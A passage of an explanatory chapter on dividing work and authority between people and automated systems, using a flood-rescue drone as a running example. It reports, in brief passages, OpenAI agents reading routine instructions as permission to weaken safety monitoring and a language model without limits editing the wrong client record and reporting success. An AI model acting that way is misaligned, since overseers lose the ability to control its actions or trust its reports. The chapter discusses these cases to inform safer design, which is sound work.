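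| Judge whether a shape is a person in need | Can contribute, but someone must check | The coordinator can judge from a clear image, and a crew at the roof can judge more reliably | The checker sees the image and the drone's doubts, foresees how long it will wait for an answer, and can ask for a closer look |
| Get the person into a boat | Cannot do it | A crew can do it, and the drone can speed it up by lighting the roof | The crew sees the drone overhead, foresees that it will hold its position, and can tell it to back off |

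The row on warm shapes shows what the method adds to a levels scheme, which would record only that the drone scans the roofs largely by itself. The table also records that crews can cover the drone's blind spot, so the drone has to send its map of poorly seen places to the boats as well as to the command post. A designer who considered only the drone's level of autonomy would probably have missed this requirement.

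In the next row, either the coordinator or a nearby crew can check a doubtful shape. The crew can do it if the link to the command post is bad, but only if the drone can reach the crew directly. This is a soft dependency because the service could manage without that second route. The last row contains a hard dependency because nobody can leave the roof without a crew.

The evidence for coactive design is limited. Its developers used the table extensively at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US contest for disaster-response robots, and found that it exposed important gaps in understanding between their humanoid robot and its operator. However, they did not compare their work with that of a similar team that didn't use the table. They cite an independent field study that supports the need the table is meant to address. In that study, scientists working with a distant robot in a desert couldn't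 watch it carry out their commands and often didn't know why it made a decision, which made problems hard to diagnose.

### What happens when the automation fails

The levels and the table help a designer describe a division of work. How good the division is depends partly on what happens when the machine fails. Researchers expect a higher degree of automation (a higher level, a later stage or more automated stages) to help while the machine works and hurt when it fails and a person has to take over. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the farther it falls.

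The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Few reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 if it fell with every step, and 0 if there was no consistent relation.

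| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall in situation awareness was only just significant, with awareness falling in five experiments, staying the same in four and rising in two. Most participants were students. And because ranks record only order, we can't tell from the figures whether a breakdown delayed people by a few seconds or caused a disaster.

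The analysts also examined six experiments in which automation crossed from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, and they concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. But only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team had helped to run both, so the correlation rests on very little data. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), an experiment with a simulated aircraft, provides some separate support. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target and they released the weapon themselves than when the computer did everything.

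The trade-off may not hold in more realistic settings. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) gave expert operators realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the simulation and its measures were unsuitable for testing the trade-off. In an exchange with Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that models of how individuals process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

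Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, compared three levels of automation in railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, even in disrupted periods, and the highest level produced the least variation in performance between signallers. These results favour automation, although a disrupted timetable is a milder test than losing the automation itself. They also found that a middle level could deliver much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost. Findings on partly automated cars are also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found drivers' workload unsuitable, while others found it similar to that of manual driving.

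These results make the lumberjack effect a risk to test for with the actual operators and tasks. They don't support a general rule that a moderate degree of automation is best, and the meta-analysis itself found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

Better machines don't remove the risk. Mica Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017): as a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over. Whether an improvement is still worth having depends on both rates. If the drone's labelling fails on a fraction *f* of flights and the coordinator catches a fraction *c* of the failures, the share of flights with an uncaught failure is

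*f* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the labelling fails on 10 per cent of flights and the coordinator catches 80 per cent of the failures, leaving uncaught failures on 2 per cent of flights. If a better version fails on 1 per cent of flights but a less attentive coordinator catches only 30 per cent of the failures, uncaught failures drop to 0.7 per cent of flights and the team is safer. If the new version instead fails on 3 per cent of flights and the coordinator catches only 20 per cent of the failures, uncaught failures rise to 2.4 per cent of flights, so the team is less safe even though the machine fails less than a third as often as before.

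Loss of skill takes longer to appear. The first supervisors of automated plants had often run them by hand, and human-factors researchers worried in the 1980s that automation depended on skills the next generation would never acquire. A coordinator who has only worked with drones may not know how to plan a search by boat. The rescue service therefore needs to rehearse searches without the drone, and should include the cost of those exercises when it decides how much to automate.

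### Levels for AI agents

Software agents have revived interest in levels, despite the Defense Science Board's advice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, distinguishes scales that rank an agent by its task performance, its role or its user's role. Readers can easily confuse these scales. For example, a "consultant" on a scale of the agent's role is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it, but the same term on a scale of the user's role means a person whom a largely independent agent consults.

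The Knight First Amendment Institute's scheme, by Feng and colleagues, classifies an agent's autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs everything the agent does, and a collaborator plans and works alongside it. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, gets into a risky state or needs permission, and an observer can only watch.

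The scheme helps a designer decide which controls the user needs. A collaborator needs a way to pass control back and forth and a shared view of progress. An approver needs the agent to ask before consequential actions, and may want to set in advance when it must ask. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers from losing interest and approving everything, which is an instance of Endsley's conundrum. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to help organisations judge how risky their agents are, and requires stricter governance at the higher levels.

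A scale built around one user is awkward for a team because a designer would have to apply it to each person separately. The coordinator might approve the drone's actions while the boat crews observe the same flight. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by looking at authority. Its five levels depend on whether an AI may carry out a task, break it into parts, start it, and change how people and AI work together. The same AI can have different levels for different tasks and contexts. The drone could be allowed to search a street and divide a district into streets, but not to start on a new district or reassign the crews. The scheme helps designers decide which kinds of authority to grant. Team Agent, for instance, was able to share a link to the unfinished poster because it could start tasks without a request.

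### Mixed levels at sea

A team design pattern describes who does what in a recurring kind of teamwork, what abilities this takes and what its drawbacks are, so that designers don't have to work out every division of labour from scratch. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents three patterns for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. It adapts an eight-level NASA scale that covers four phases of a decision: observing, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting.

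Two of the patterns each use one level throughout. In "task delegation", at level 4, the system proposes tasks, a person selects one and the system carries it out. In "goal delegation", at level 6, a person sets goals, the system generates tasks and starts on the best one, and the person can intervene only after it has begun. Two experts in naval operations tried an interface for each pattern in a scenario that built up from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither pattern was clearly preferable in every situation, so van Tuijn and colleagues combined them and showed the result to two more experts.

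In the mixed pattern, the system gathers, filters and interprets sensor data mostly by itself, though the operator can see the unfiltered data. It then ranks possible actions and explains its ranking, and the operator can overrule it and choose a different action. The system carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats apart. Safety-critical or escalatory actions need the operator's approval, and the team can lock this requirement before the mission so that nobody can switch it off at sea.

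This pattern helps a designer decide where in a decision people should be most involved. It is consistent with the meta-analysis because it leaves the important choices of action to people. However, there is little evidence that it works better than a uniform level. Only four experts took part, with one pair assessing the uniform patterns and another the mixed one, and van Tuijn and colleagues concede that they have not fully evaluated the benefits they claim. They also warn that operators may lose track of who is in control, or rely too heavily on the system's interpretation when deciding.

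The pattern is inconsistent about human approval, and anyone who copies it should resolve this first. In its main description, the system carries out safety-critical actions only after a human approves them, but the accompanying design for the operator's screen also allows them once a visible countdown has run out. This is the difference between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and an operator facing an acute threat is especially likely to miss a countdown. If the rescue service used the pattern to divert boats, the system could send a crew away from a street because the coordinator was on another call and missed the countdown. The service would have to state in writing whether a lack of response counts as approval.

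## Writing the rules of conduct the team works by

A division of work leaves many questions open, such as whether a missed countdown counts as approval. In the interdependence table, the coordinator or a nearby crew judges doubtful shapes, but there is no limit on how long the drone should wait for their answer. When a machine joins the team, somebody has to settle such questions beforehand and write down the decisions.

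### From expectations to a working agreement

A working agreement states explicitly, before work starts, who does what, when control passes from one team member to another, who may override whom and what each must report. Air traffic control has used similar documents for decades. Neighbouring control centres sign letters of agreement that fix how they coordinate and pass aircraft to each other, as Los Angeles and Tijuana did in 1990. Controllers on each side can then plan for traffic from the other without negotiating over every aircraft.

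Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity to explain why such agreements are needed. Two flatmates intend to clean their living room. One will use only ecological products, which somebody has to buy, and the other wants to use the cheap ones in the cupboard. They share a goal, but their plans conflict. Bratman requires that such plans "mesh", so the flatmates have to agree on how to do the job and who will do each part.

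The team needs more than an agreement about tasks. If one flatmate vacuums in the morning, the other mops in the evening and they have no other contact, Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation". It falls short of collaboration because neither responds to what the other does. A drone that searched its streets and reported only after landing would cooperate in the same way, so the agreement must also require it to report during the flight. Bratman's account covers pairs of equals, whereas a rescue service has ranks, so the account helps explain why the team needs an agreement but can't settle who has final authority.

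The rescue service might begin with three rules:

- **Permission.** The drone may descend to 15 metres above any roof in its district to check a warm shape, without asking.
- **Prohibition.** The drone must not fly within 100 metres of the hospital's helicopter pad.
- **Obligation.** When the drone detects a possible person, it must send the position and an image to the coordinator and the nearest crew within ten seconds, and mark a doubtful sighting as doubtful.

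The permission means the drone does not have to ask the coordinator at every roof. The prohibition lets helicopter pilots land without looking out for the drone. The obligation also marks a transition point, because people take over judging the sighting once the report arrives. The service would add that the coordinator can call the drone away from a roof at any time, and would specify what happens if nobody answers. For example, after two minutes the drone could move on and leave the sighting open, so that nobody mistakes silence for a decision that the roof is empty.

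No team can write down its whole Basic Compact. The expectations most worth writing down are those that team members would state differently and that would cause serious problems if misunderstood. The service could find some of these by asking the coordinator and the crews separately what the drone will do in a given situation. If their answers differ, the agreement is probably missing a rule for that situation.

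### Making the rules machine-readable

A drone's software can't apply a written rule about a hospital until somebody translates it into a form the software can use. KAoS, a system for governing software agents and robots, expresses rules as policies, which are enforceable constraints on actions that a machine can perform in a given situation. Authorisation policies permit or forbid an action, and obligation policies require an action or waive the requirement. The policies are kept outside the robots' own programs, so one rule can govern several kinds of robot and people can change it during a mission. For example, a policy can require robots to give a warning before they move but let each robot use its own signal. The policy's author can limit the requirement to times when somebody is within five feet.

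Another KAoS policy obliges a robot to notify whoever requested an action when the action is finished. Suppose someone sends a robot to fetch a wrench from the garage, and the robot finds the door locked. KAoS counts failure as a way of finishing, so the robot must report back. Under this rule, a person who has heard nothing can assume that the robot is still on its way. That assumption could be wrong if the robot's radio has failed, so the rescue service could oblige the drone to send a short signal every minute.

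The developers of KAoS demonstrated these policies with two people and five robots that searched a cluttered pier for an intruder. During the mission, the commander added a rule by voice that required each team leader to report when the team was in position. The rules worked on real robots, but nobody knows whether they improved the search because the demonstration had no comparison group.

Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) describe SAIL, a software layer between people and autonomous machines, and HATCL, the language in which its parts exchange messages. One of their example rules bans a particular drone from flying over a village. They compare policies like those in KAoS to laws, which apply to a whole group, and work agreements to contracts between two parties. One party proposes an agreement and the other accepts or rejects it. An accepted agreement is dormant until its condition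 is met. The party that owes the action must then perform it before a deadline, or it violates the agreement. For example, the drone's duty to report would be dormant over empty streets, become active when the drone detected a possible person, and be violated if ten seconds passed without a report.

There can be good reasons to let a machine reject an agreement. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a person who orders a drone back to the command post. The drone's battery may be too low for the trip, the route may expose it to hostile fire, or it may be seconds away from completing an earlier order to photograph something. In each case the person would probably rather hear about the problem, or a better alternative, than have the drone try and fail. Whether the person can then insist depends on the rules about authority.

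Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose similar commitments for teams of programmers and software agents. They write a commitment as C(x, y, r, u), meaning that x commits to y that if r holds, u will come about. The drone's duty to the coordinator would be

C(drone, coordinator, possible person detected, sighting reported within ten seconds)

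Commitments can also bind people. In one of Dam and colleagues' examples, a team leader tells a coding agent that a review of its proposed change will follow in the next 24 hours. A language model turns this into a formal commitment by the leader to review the change within 24 hours if the agent submits it. This may change the promise. In ordinary speech the 24 hours run from the moment the leader speaks, but the formal version can be read as starting them when the agent submits. If the agent submits 20 hours later, the two deadlines are 20 hours apart. A system that translates speech into commitments should therefore show people the result before it takes effect.

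Dam and colleagues want agents to check their goals, plans and actions against the norms. For example, an agent would discard a plan to write secret access keys into the code. If a badly configured tool broke a norm by recording users' internet addresses, the agent would detect this and delete them. By 2025 they had built the core of a single agent but had yet to add the reasoning about norms or run trials with practitioners.

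Someone must also connect the words of a rule to whatever controls the machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this connection a semantic anchor, and illustrate it with a ban on left turns. If the machine's program contains a command to turn left, a programmer can make the command depend on permission. If the machine instead steers by a map that scores the desirability of each place, the anchor gives places on the left a low score. The first anchor blocks left turns, but the second only makes them unlikely, and the machine might still turn left if everywhere else scored worse. A teammate who has read only the words of the rule can't tell which anchor the machine uses.

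Connecting a rule to a neural network is even harder, because the network represents a concept as a pattern spread over many elements, not as a single variable. Van Diggelen and colleagues left this problem open.

### When two rules conflict

People who write rules separately will eventually write two that conflict. KAoS compares each new policy with the existing ones and warns the author about any conflict it cannot resolve. For example, one KAoS policy obliges robots to acknowledge every request. Two others waive this duty for questions and remote steering commands, because a robot shows that it received the message by answering or starting to move. The waivers contradict the general rule, so the designers gave them higher priority.

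Suppose the rescue service adds a rule that the drone must take a second look at a roof whenever a crew asks, and a crew asks about a roof 60 metres from the hospital's helicopter pad. The new obligation requires the flight, but the prohibition forbids it. The permission to descend over any roof in the district also applies, and on its own would allow the flight. If nobody has ranked the rules, the drone's response may depend on something arbitrary, such as the order in which a programmer entered them.

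If the service ranks prohibitions above obligations and obligations above permissions, the drone stays out of the zone, but somebody still has to check the roof. Dam and colleagues propose linking the violation of a commitment to a secondary commitment that contains the remedy. The drone could be obliged to tell the crew and the coordinator at once that it can't make the flight, and to film the roof from the edge of the zone. The crew would then know that it may have to go by boat.

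Ranking rules by type is simple but sometimes gives a bad answer. Suppose the hospital asks for a rule obliging the drone to inspect the hospital's roof on request. The roof lies inside the forbidden zone, so under this ranking the new rule would never take effect. Letting the narrower rule prevail, as in the KAoS example, would send the drone to the roof, possibly into the path of a helicopter. Neither principle is safe in every case, so the service would do better to look for likely conflicts before the flight and resolve them with written exceptions, for example that the drone may enter the zone once the hospital has closed the pad. Crews in a moving boat can also remember an exception more easily than they can work out a ranking.

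### Enforcing rules from outside or training them in

Developers can also try to build norms into the machine itself by training a language model on people's judgements of its answers, or on written principles, until it tends to behave acceptably. These learned norms can extend to situations nobody listed and to vague expectations, such as not embarrassing a colleague, but the model may not always follow them.

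A rule that a separate program enforces, like the flight controller's limit on the drone's district, holds whatever the model produces, provided that the program works and the model can't get around it. However, the program can only apply rules about things it can detect, such as the distance to a helicopter pad. It can't determine whether a message will embarrass a colleague. It is also better at enforcing prohibitions than obligations. It can block a flight into the forbidden zone, but it can't make the drone notice a person on a roof.

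Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested outside enforcement in business software that keeps client records. Their system describes each action in a typed action contract, which specifies the information the action needs, who may perform it and which checks must come first. The system shows the language model only the actions that the current user may perform. The model can propose an action, but the business software carries it out. If information is missing, the system returns an error that names the missing items. If several clients match a name, the user has to choose one, and a job with several steps waits for the user's approval.

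Sohail and Haider ran 25 tasks, most of them designed to provoke mistakes. They ran each task once with all the limits on and once with the permission filter, validation checks and approval step switched off.

| | With the limits | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes to records | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks in which a person intervened | 8 | 0 |
| Time per routine action | about 6 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

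Both unsafe changes affected the wrong client. In one task, a user asked the model to change John's phone number, but the records contained three Johns. Without the limits, the model picked the wrong one and reported success. An ordinary permission check could not have caught this, because the user was allowed to edit all three records. By contrast, the business software's permission checks stopped every unauthorised action even with the new limits off.

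Surprisingly, the model completed more tasks with the limits than without them. Sohail and Haider attribute much of this to better feedback. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and a phone number, the model with limits asked for them and finished after one exchange, while the model without limits guessed and needed three. But the model finished all the tasks of this kind either way, so they don't explain the difference. Without the limits, it failed eight tasks, of which four involved ambiguous names, three had several steps and one was routine. For the tasks with ambiguous names or several steps, the limits worked by having a person choose a client or approve a plan. The experiment therefore partly measured the value of asking for help, and the six extra tasks took eight interventions.

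It is also a small study by two people testing their own system. They used one application and one model, GPT-4o-mini, which was cheap and fairly weak even when they chose it and is now far behind the best. Because they switched off three limits together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. They argue that one trial is enough for a rule enforced by code, because repeating the check would give the same result. This is reasonable for the permission filter but not for the handling of ambiguous names, which depends on the model's behaviour and succeeded in three cases out of four. The study is good evidence that limits need not make a machine less useful, but only weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

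### When a machine breaks an unwritten norm

Many norms are never written into a working agreement, and people notice them only when somebody breaks one. In *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2022) studied how such a breach affects a team. Forty teams, each with two people and one autonomous teammate, completed three simulated missions. In each mission the machine did something ethical or unethical and then apologised for it or denied it. Teams with an unethical machine trusted the machine and the team as a whole less, and neither apologies nor denials effectively restored that trust.

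The violations did not lower the teams' scores, and teams with an unethical machine took less time. An organisation that tracked only speed and results would therefore have missed the damage and might have preferred the machine that caused it.

*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teaming* (Textor, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports two further studies. In one, people read scenarios in which a machine recommended actions that followed or violated ethical principles. Violating any of the principles reduced trust, but people's judgments of how unethical the machine was depended on which principle it violated. In the other, participants discussed a simulated teammate that had acted unethically during a team task. Again, its apologies and denials did not repair their trust, but they thought it could still be trusted to perform tasks. People apparently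 distinguish between trusting a machine's competence and trusting its conduct. The two papers share most of their authors, so they do not independently confirm each other.

Trust seems easier to repair after an ordinary mistake. According to research reviewed in *When Robots Say No* (2025), an apology can help when people attribute the error to a lack of competence. But in an experiment with repeated violations, no apology, denial, promise or explanation brought trust back to its earlier level, perhaps because each new violation came before trust could recover. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) lists an explanation combined with an apology among the most effective repairs. It also cites a study in which a robot that made a promise and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*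 (2022) found that apologies affected trust among civilians but found no such effect among military participants.

These studies mostly treat restored trust as a success, but it is one only if the machine has become more trustworthy. Suppose the drone frightens a family stranded on a roof by hovering just above them, and the crew that rescues them complains. If nobody changes the drone's rules, it will do the same at the next roof, and the crew is right to trust it less. An apology that restored their trust would mislead them. The service should first change the rule, for example by setting a minimum distance from people, and then tell the crew what it changed.

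### How written rules fail

Some rules fail because they leave something out. The drone's agreement requires it to report possible people but doesn't mention flood walls, so a drone following it exactly could fly past a wall that was about to give way without reporting it. The service could add a general duty to report anything that might endanger the crews. This would cover many more cases but leave the machine to judge what is dangerous, which brings back the uncertainty of learned norms.

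Other rules go out of date. An early version of Sohail and Haider's system worked out a user's permissions only at the start of a session, so it missed later changes in the user's role. The drone's agreement would fail in the same way if the helicopters moved to a football pitch at noon, since the drone would keep avoiding the empty pad and could fly over the pitch. A rule that refers to "any active landing site" would last longer, provided somebody keeps the drone's list of sites up to date.

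A strict rule with an error in it can also block proper work. One of Sohail and Haider's contracts lacked default values for two details of a client's record, and the system rejected five attempts in a row before they corrected the contract. This is a nuisance in an office, but during a flood people might respond by switching off the checks altogether. The service should therefore test its rules on ordinary requests as well as forbidden ones.

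Following a rule too literally causes a different problem. The drone must report every possible person within ten seconds. Over a street full of warm chimneys and stray dogs, it might send 40 doubtful reports in a few minutes, and the coordinator could easily miss the one that showed a child. Each report would comply with the rule, but together they could defeat its purpose, which was to get help to people quickly. The service could let the drone group doubtful sightings by street and send only the clearest immediately, although a real person in a poor image would then wait longer.

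The opposite mistake is to read an instruction as permission for more than the speaker meant. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The drone could make a similar mistake if the coordinator told it to do whatever it takes to find a missing child. The coordinator would mean that it should search faster and postpone other streets, but the words could also cover flying across the helicopter pad. Under the working agreement, therefore, no general instruction should lift a prohibition, and anyone who wants an exception should have to name the rule.

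## Placing the machine in the chain of authority

Requiring people to name the prohibition they want lifted leaves open who may lift it. If a boat crew tells the drone to cross the helicopter zone, the drone's software needs a way to determine whether a crew may give that order. The rescue service has to decide who may give each kind of instruction and who answers for the result.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

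These decisions are easier if the service distinguishes between ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability is having the means to do something, including the skill, the information and the time. Authority is being allowed to do it. Control is actually influencing what happens. Responsibility is a duty that someone assigns before the work and that the holder answers for afterwards. The drone has the ability to search the next district but not the authority. A coordinator who is busy on the telephone has the authority to steer the drone but isn't controlling it.

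A sensible design gives nobody more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Suppose the service makes the coordinator responsible for any collision between the drone and a helicopter. The drone chooses its own height, and the coordinator's screen updates every ten seconds, in which time a helicopter flying at 50 metres a second covers 500 metres. The coordinator has the authority to order the drone down but can't see the danger in time to do so. This puts the coordinator in a double bind, because calling the drone down at every doubt would delay the search, leaving it alone risks a collision, and the coordinator would answer for either outcome. The service could add a live position feed and an alarm, or make whoever wrote the rules on height responsible instead.

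Authority to perform an action also differs from authority to change who may perform it. The drone may choose its route, but if it could also grant itself the right to choose districts, the service's other limits would barely constrain it. It is safer for the machine to propose such a change and for a person to decide.

Finally, everyone has to agree on who is in control at any given moment. If two coordinators change shifts and each thinks the other is in control of the drone, nobody is supervising it. If both think they are in control, the drone may receive contradictory orders. Pilots avoid both problems with set phrases. One says "I take control" and the other confirms it.

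### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility exceeds authority or ability, the wrong person may take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a human operator who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, and blaming the operator similarly protects the system's reputation.

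One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had acted on wrong information and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters.

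Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to correct a stall. Elish argues that highly automated flying had left them poorly prepared to take over. Under the rules for certifying autopilots, the software counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so when the handover fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

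On 21 May 2026 an appeals court in Paris convicted Air France and the manufacturer, Airbus, of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both had been acquitted in 2023, and both said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and a 2019 decision by investigating judges to dismiss the case. Elish's argument concerns public blame more than legal liability, so the conviction doesn't refute it. It does show that blaming the operators early need not settle who is liable, although here the conviction came 17 years after the crash.

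Elish's evidence consists of a few well-known accidents, which cannot show how often operators take undue blame. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, but by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The concept also does not imply that operators are blameless, since the pilots of flight 447 did make serious mistakes. The service can use the concept before an accident to check how each person it makes responsible for something would learn of a problem, and what they could do about it in the time available.

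### Who may do what with the drone

The service can now write down who holds each power over the drone. The assignment below adds a flight safety manager, who sets the drone's limits before the flood and doesn't direct the search.

| Power | Who holds it | What the holder answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Send the drone to a district | The coordinator on duty | The order in which districts are searched |
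| Request a second look at a roof | Any boat crew | The accuracy of what the crew reports |
| Overrule the drone's choice of street or roof | The coordinator | Any delay or danger the change causes |
| Tighten a limit | The coordinator or the flight safety manager | The searching time lost |
| Loosen a limit or grant an exception | The flight safety manager | The evidence that the change is safe |
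| Stop the drone | Anyone on the team | Nothing, if the person acted in good faith |
| Restart it after a stop | The coordinator | Checking that the reason for the stop has gone |

More people have the authority to make the drone safer than to make it less safe. Anyone may stop it, because the most junior person may be the first to notice danger. A mistaken stop can leave somebody waiting on a roof, so the service should log every stop and look for patterns. It should not punish honest mistakes, because a crew that expected a reprimand might hesitate to stop the drone.

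The manufacturer is responsible for defects, and the service for training and equipment. The drone cannot be held responsible, because it can neither compensate a victim nor be punished. A court may divide liability differently, but the table still shows people what they must look after.

Instructions will sometimes conflict, so the drone also needs a ranking:

1. limits set before the flight, including the duty to avoid other aircraft
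2. an order to stop
3. the coordinator's other orders
4. requests from boat crews
5. the drone's own plan.

If a crew asks for a second look while the coordinator is sending the drone to the far end of the district, the drone follows the coordinator and tells the crew it has declined their request. If someone orders a stop while the drone is in a helicopter's path, the drone moves out of the way before stopping.

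This last rule conflicts with the common design principle that the human must have final authority over the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, argue that this principle is correct only in some contexts. People cannot use final authority in an emergency that is over before they can react. Even so, a European prototype of a highly automated car, which could take over when the driver had no time to respond, still let the driver override it because the law required this.

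The drone's duty to avoid aircraft should probably outrank the coordinator's orders, because the coordinator sees the helicopter later than the drone does and might overrule a necessary manoeuvre. People still decide, because the flight safety manager approves the rule beforehand and answers for it. But the exception should be narrow, because a drone that could disregard orders whenever it detected "danger" would have far more authority than one that may only move out of an aircraft's path.

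### Ranked instructions for AI agents

Developers of general-purpose AI face the same problem on a larger scale, because their models take instructions from many people the developers will never meet. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranked instructions in five levels. Root rules came first, and nobody using the model could override them. System rules set by OpenAI came next, followed by instructions from an application's developer and then from its user. Guidelines came last, as defaults that users and developers could change. Text in a web page, file or tool result had no authority by default.

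Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes three main sources of instructions: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude generally trusts them in that order, but the order isn't strict. For example, operators can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against users' basic interests. Under the constitution, Claude should also not undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or stop it.

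The rule about text without authority would also be useful in the flood. If someone has painted "land here" on a roof, the drone should report the words to the coordinator rather than obey them, because otherwise anyone could command it by painting a message. However, developers mostly train these rankings of authority into their models, so the rescue service should still enforce the drone's most important limits from outside the model.

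Ranking becomes harder when one agent gives work to another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation should cover the transfer of authority and responsibility, and specify roles and boundaries, as well as split up the task. Under Anthropic's constitution, when Claude directs other copies of itself, it should treat what they send back as information, not orders.

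Suppose the drone can ask a second drone, borrowed from the police, to film the other side of a street. It should be able to pass on only the authority it holds, so it cannot permit the second drone to enter the helicopter zone. Each request should also include the name of the person whose order the drone is following. Otherwise, after several requests, the coordinator might find a drone over the wrong district and be unable to tell who sent it.

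### What experts want from a chain of command

McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, surveyed 12 people with military backgrounds about a simulated environment for research on human-AI teams. Ten agreed that machine teammates in it must be able to follow a chain of command, one was neutral and one disagreed, for an average of 4.25 on a five-point scale. In a second report with the same title, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) put the statement to researchers. Six of the eight who answered agreed and two were neutral, for an average of 4.00.

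The samples are small, and all 12 military respondents worked for the company that ran the survey. Most had little or no experience with autonomous systems. The question was also about features of a research tool, so the answers are weak evidence of what would work in the field. One respondent thought the chain of command need not constrain a machine unless it was in fully automatic mode.

The military respondents agreed even more strongly, at 4.50, that a machine should accept guidance from its teammates as conditions and priorities change. This can conflict with following a chain of command, for example when a crew asks the drone to stay and a coordinator orders it away. A designer who built in both features without ranking them would leave the drone to resolve the conflict.

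The structure of the team affects how often this happens. Six of the 12 described teams that coordinate forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace as hierarchies. Three said that members worked mostly in parallel under a clear director, and three didn't know enough to answer. Several also described a matrix organised by domain, such as air or sea, and by function, such as intelligence or missile defence. In a matrix, a machine could receive orders from both the head of its domain and the head of its function, so it needs a rule for deciding between them.

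Eight of the 12 also rejected the idea that people and machines should have interchangeable roles. If they were interchangeable, a machine that took over a person's post might acquire all the powers of that post. For example, if the coordinator falls ill, software might be able to keep the map of searched streets up to date, but that should not give it the right to send crews into danger.

Experiments offer limited help in choosing a structure. In the most common arrangement in Hughes and Habli's review, an AI advises one person. Researchers can use this arrangement to test whether that person uses the advice well, but not to learn what a machine should do when two people of different rank disagree.

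### Safety as control from above and feedback from below

People who hold authority also need to know what is happening. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a model of accidents that deals with this problem. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis that Leveson supervised, explains the model and applies it to a military accident.

Leveson argues that a complex system can fail even when every part works as intended, because the parts interact unsafely. Safety therefore belongs to the whole system, and people maintain it by constraining how the parts behave and interact. Traditional analyses instead describe an accident as a chain of events, in which one failure causes the next, and often stop at an operator's mistake.

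The model arranges a system in levels, such as a regulator, a company, its managers, its operators and the machine. Each level constrains the one below it, and information about whether the constraints are working travels back up. Anyone or anything that controls a process needs four things:

- **A goal**, which is the safety constraint to enforce.
- **A means of action**, which is a way to influence the level below.
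- **Observability**, which is feedback about what is happening there.
- **A model of the process**, which is a picture of its present state and how it will respond.

Accidents most often happen when the controller's model no longer matches the process. The controller may then fail to act, act too early or too late, stop too soon, or do something unsafe. The level below may also fail to carry out a correct instruction.

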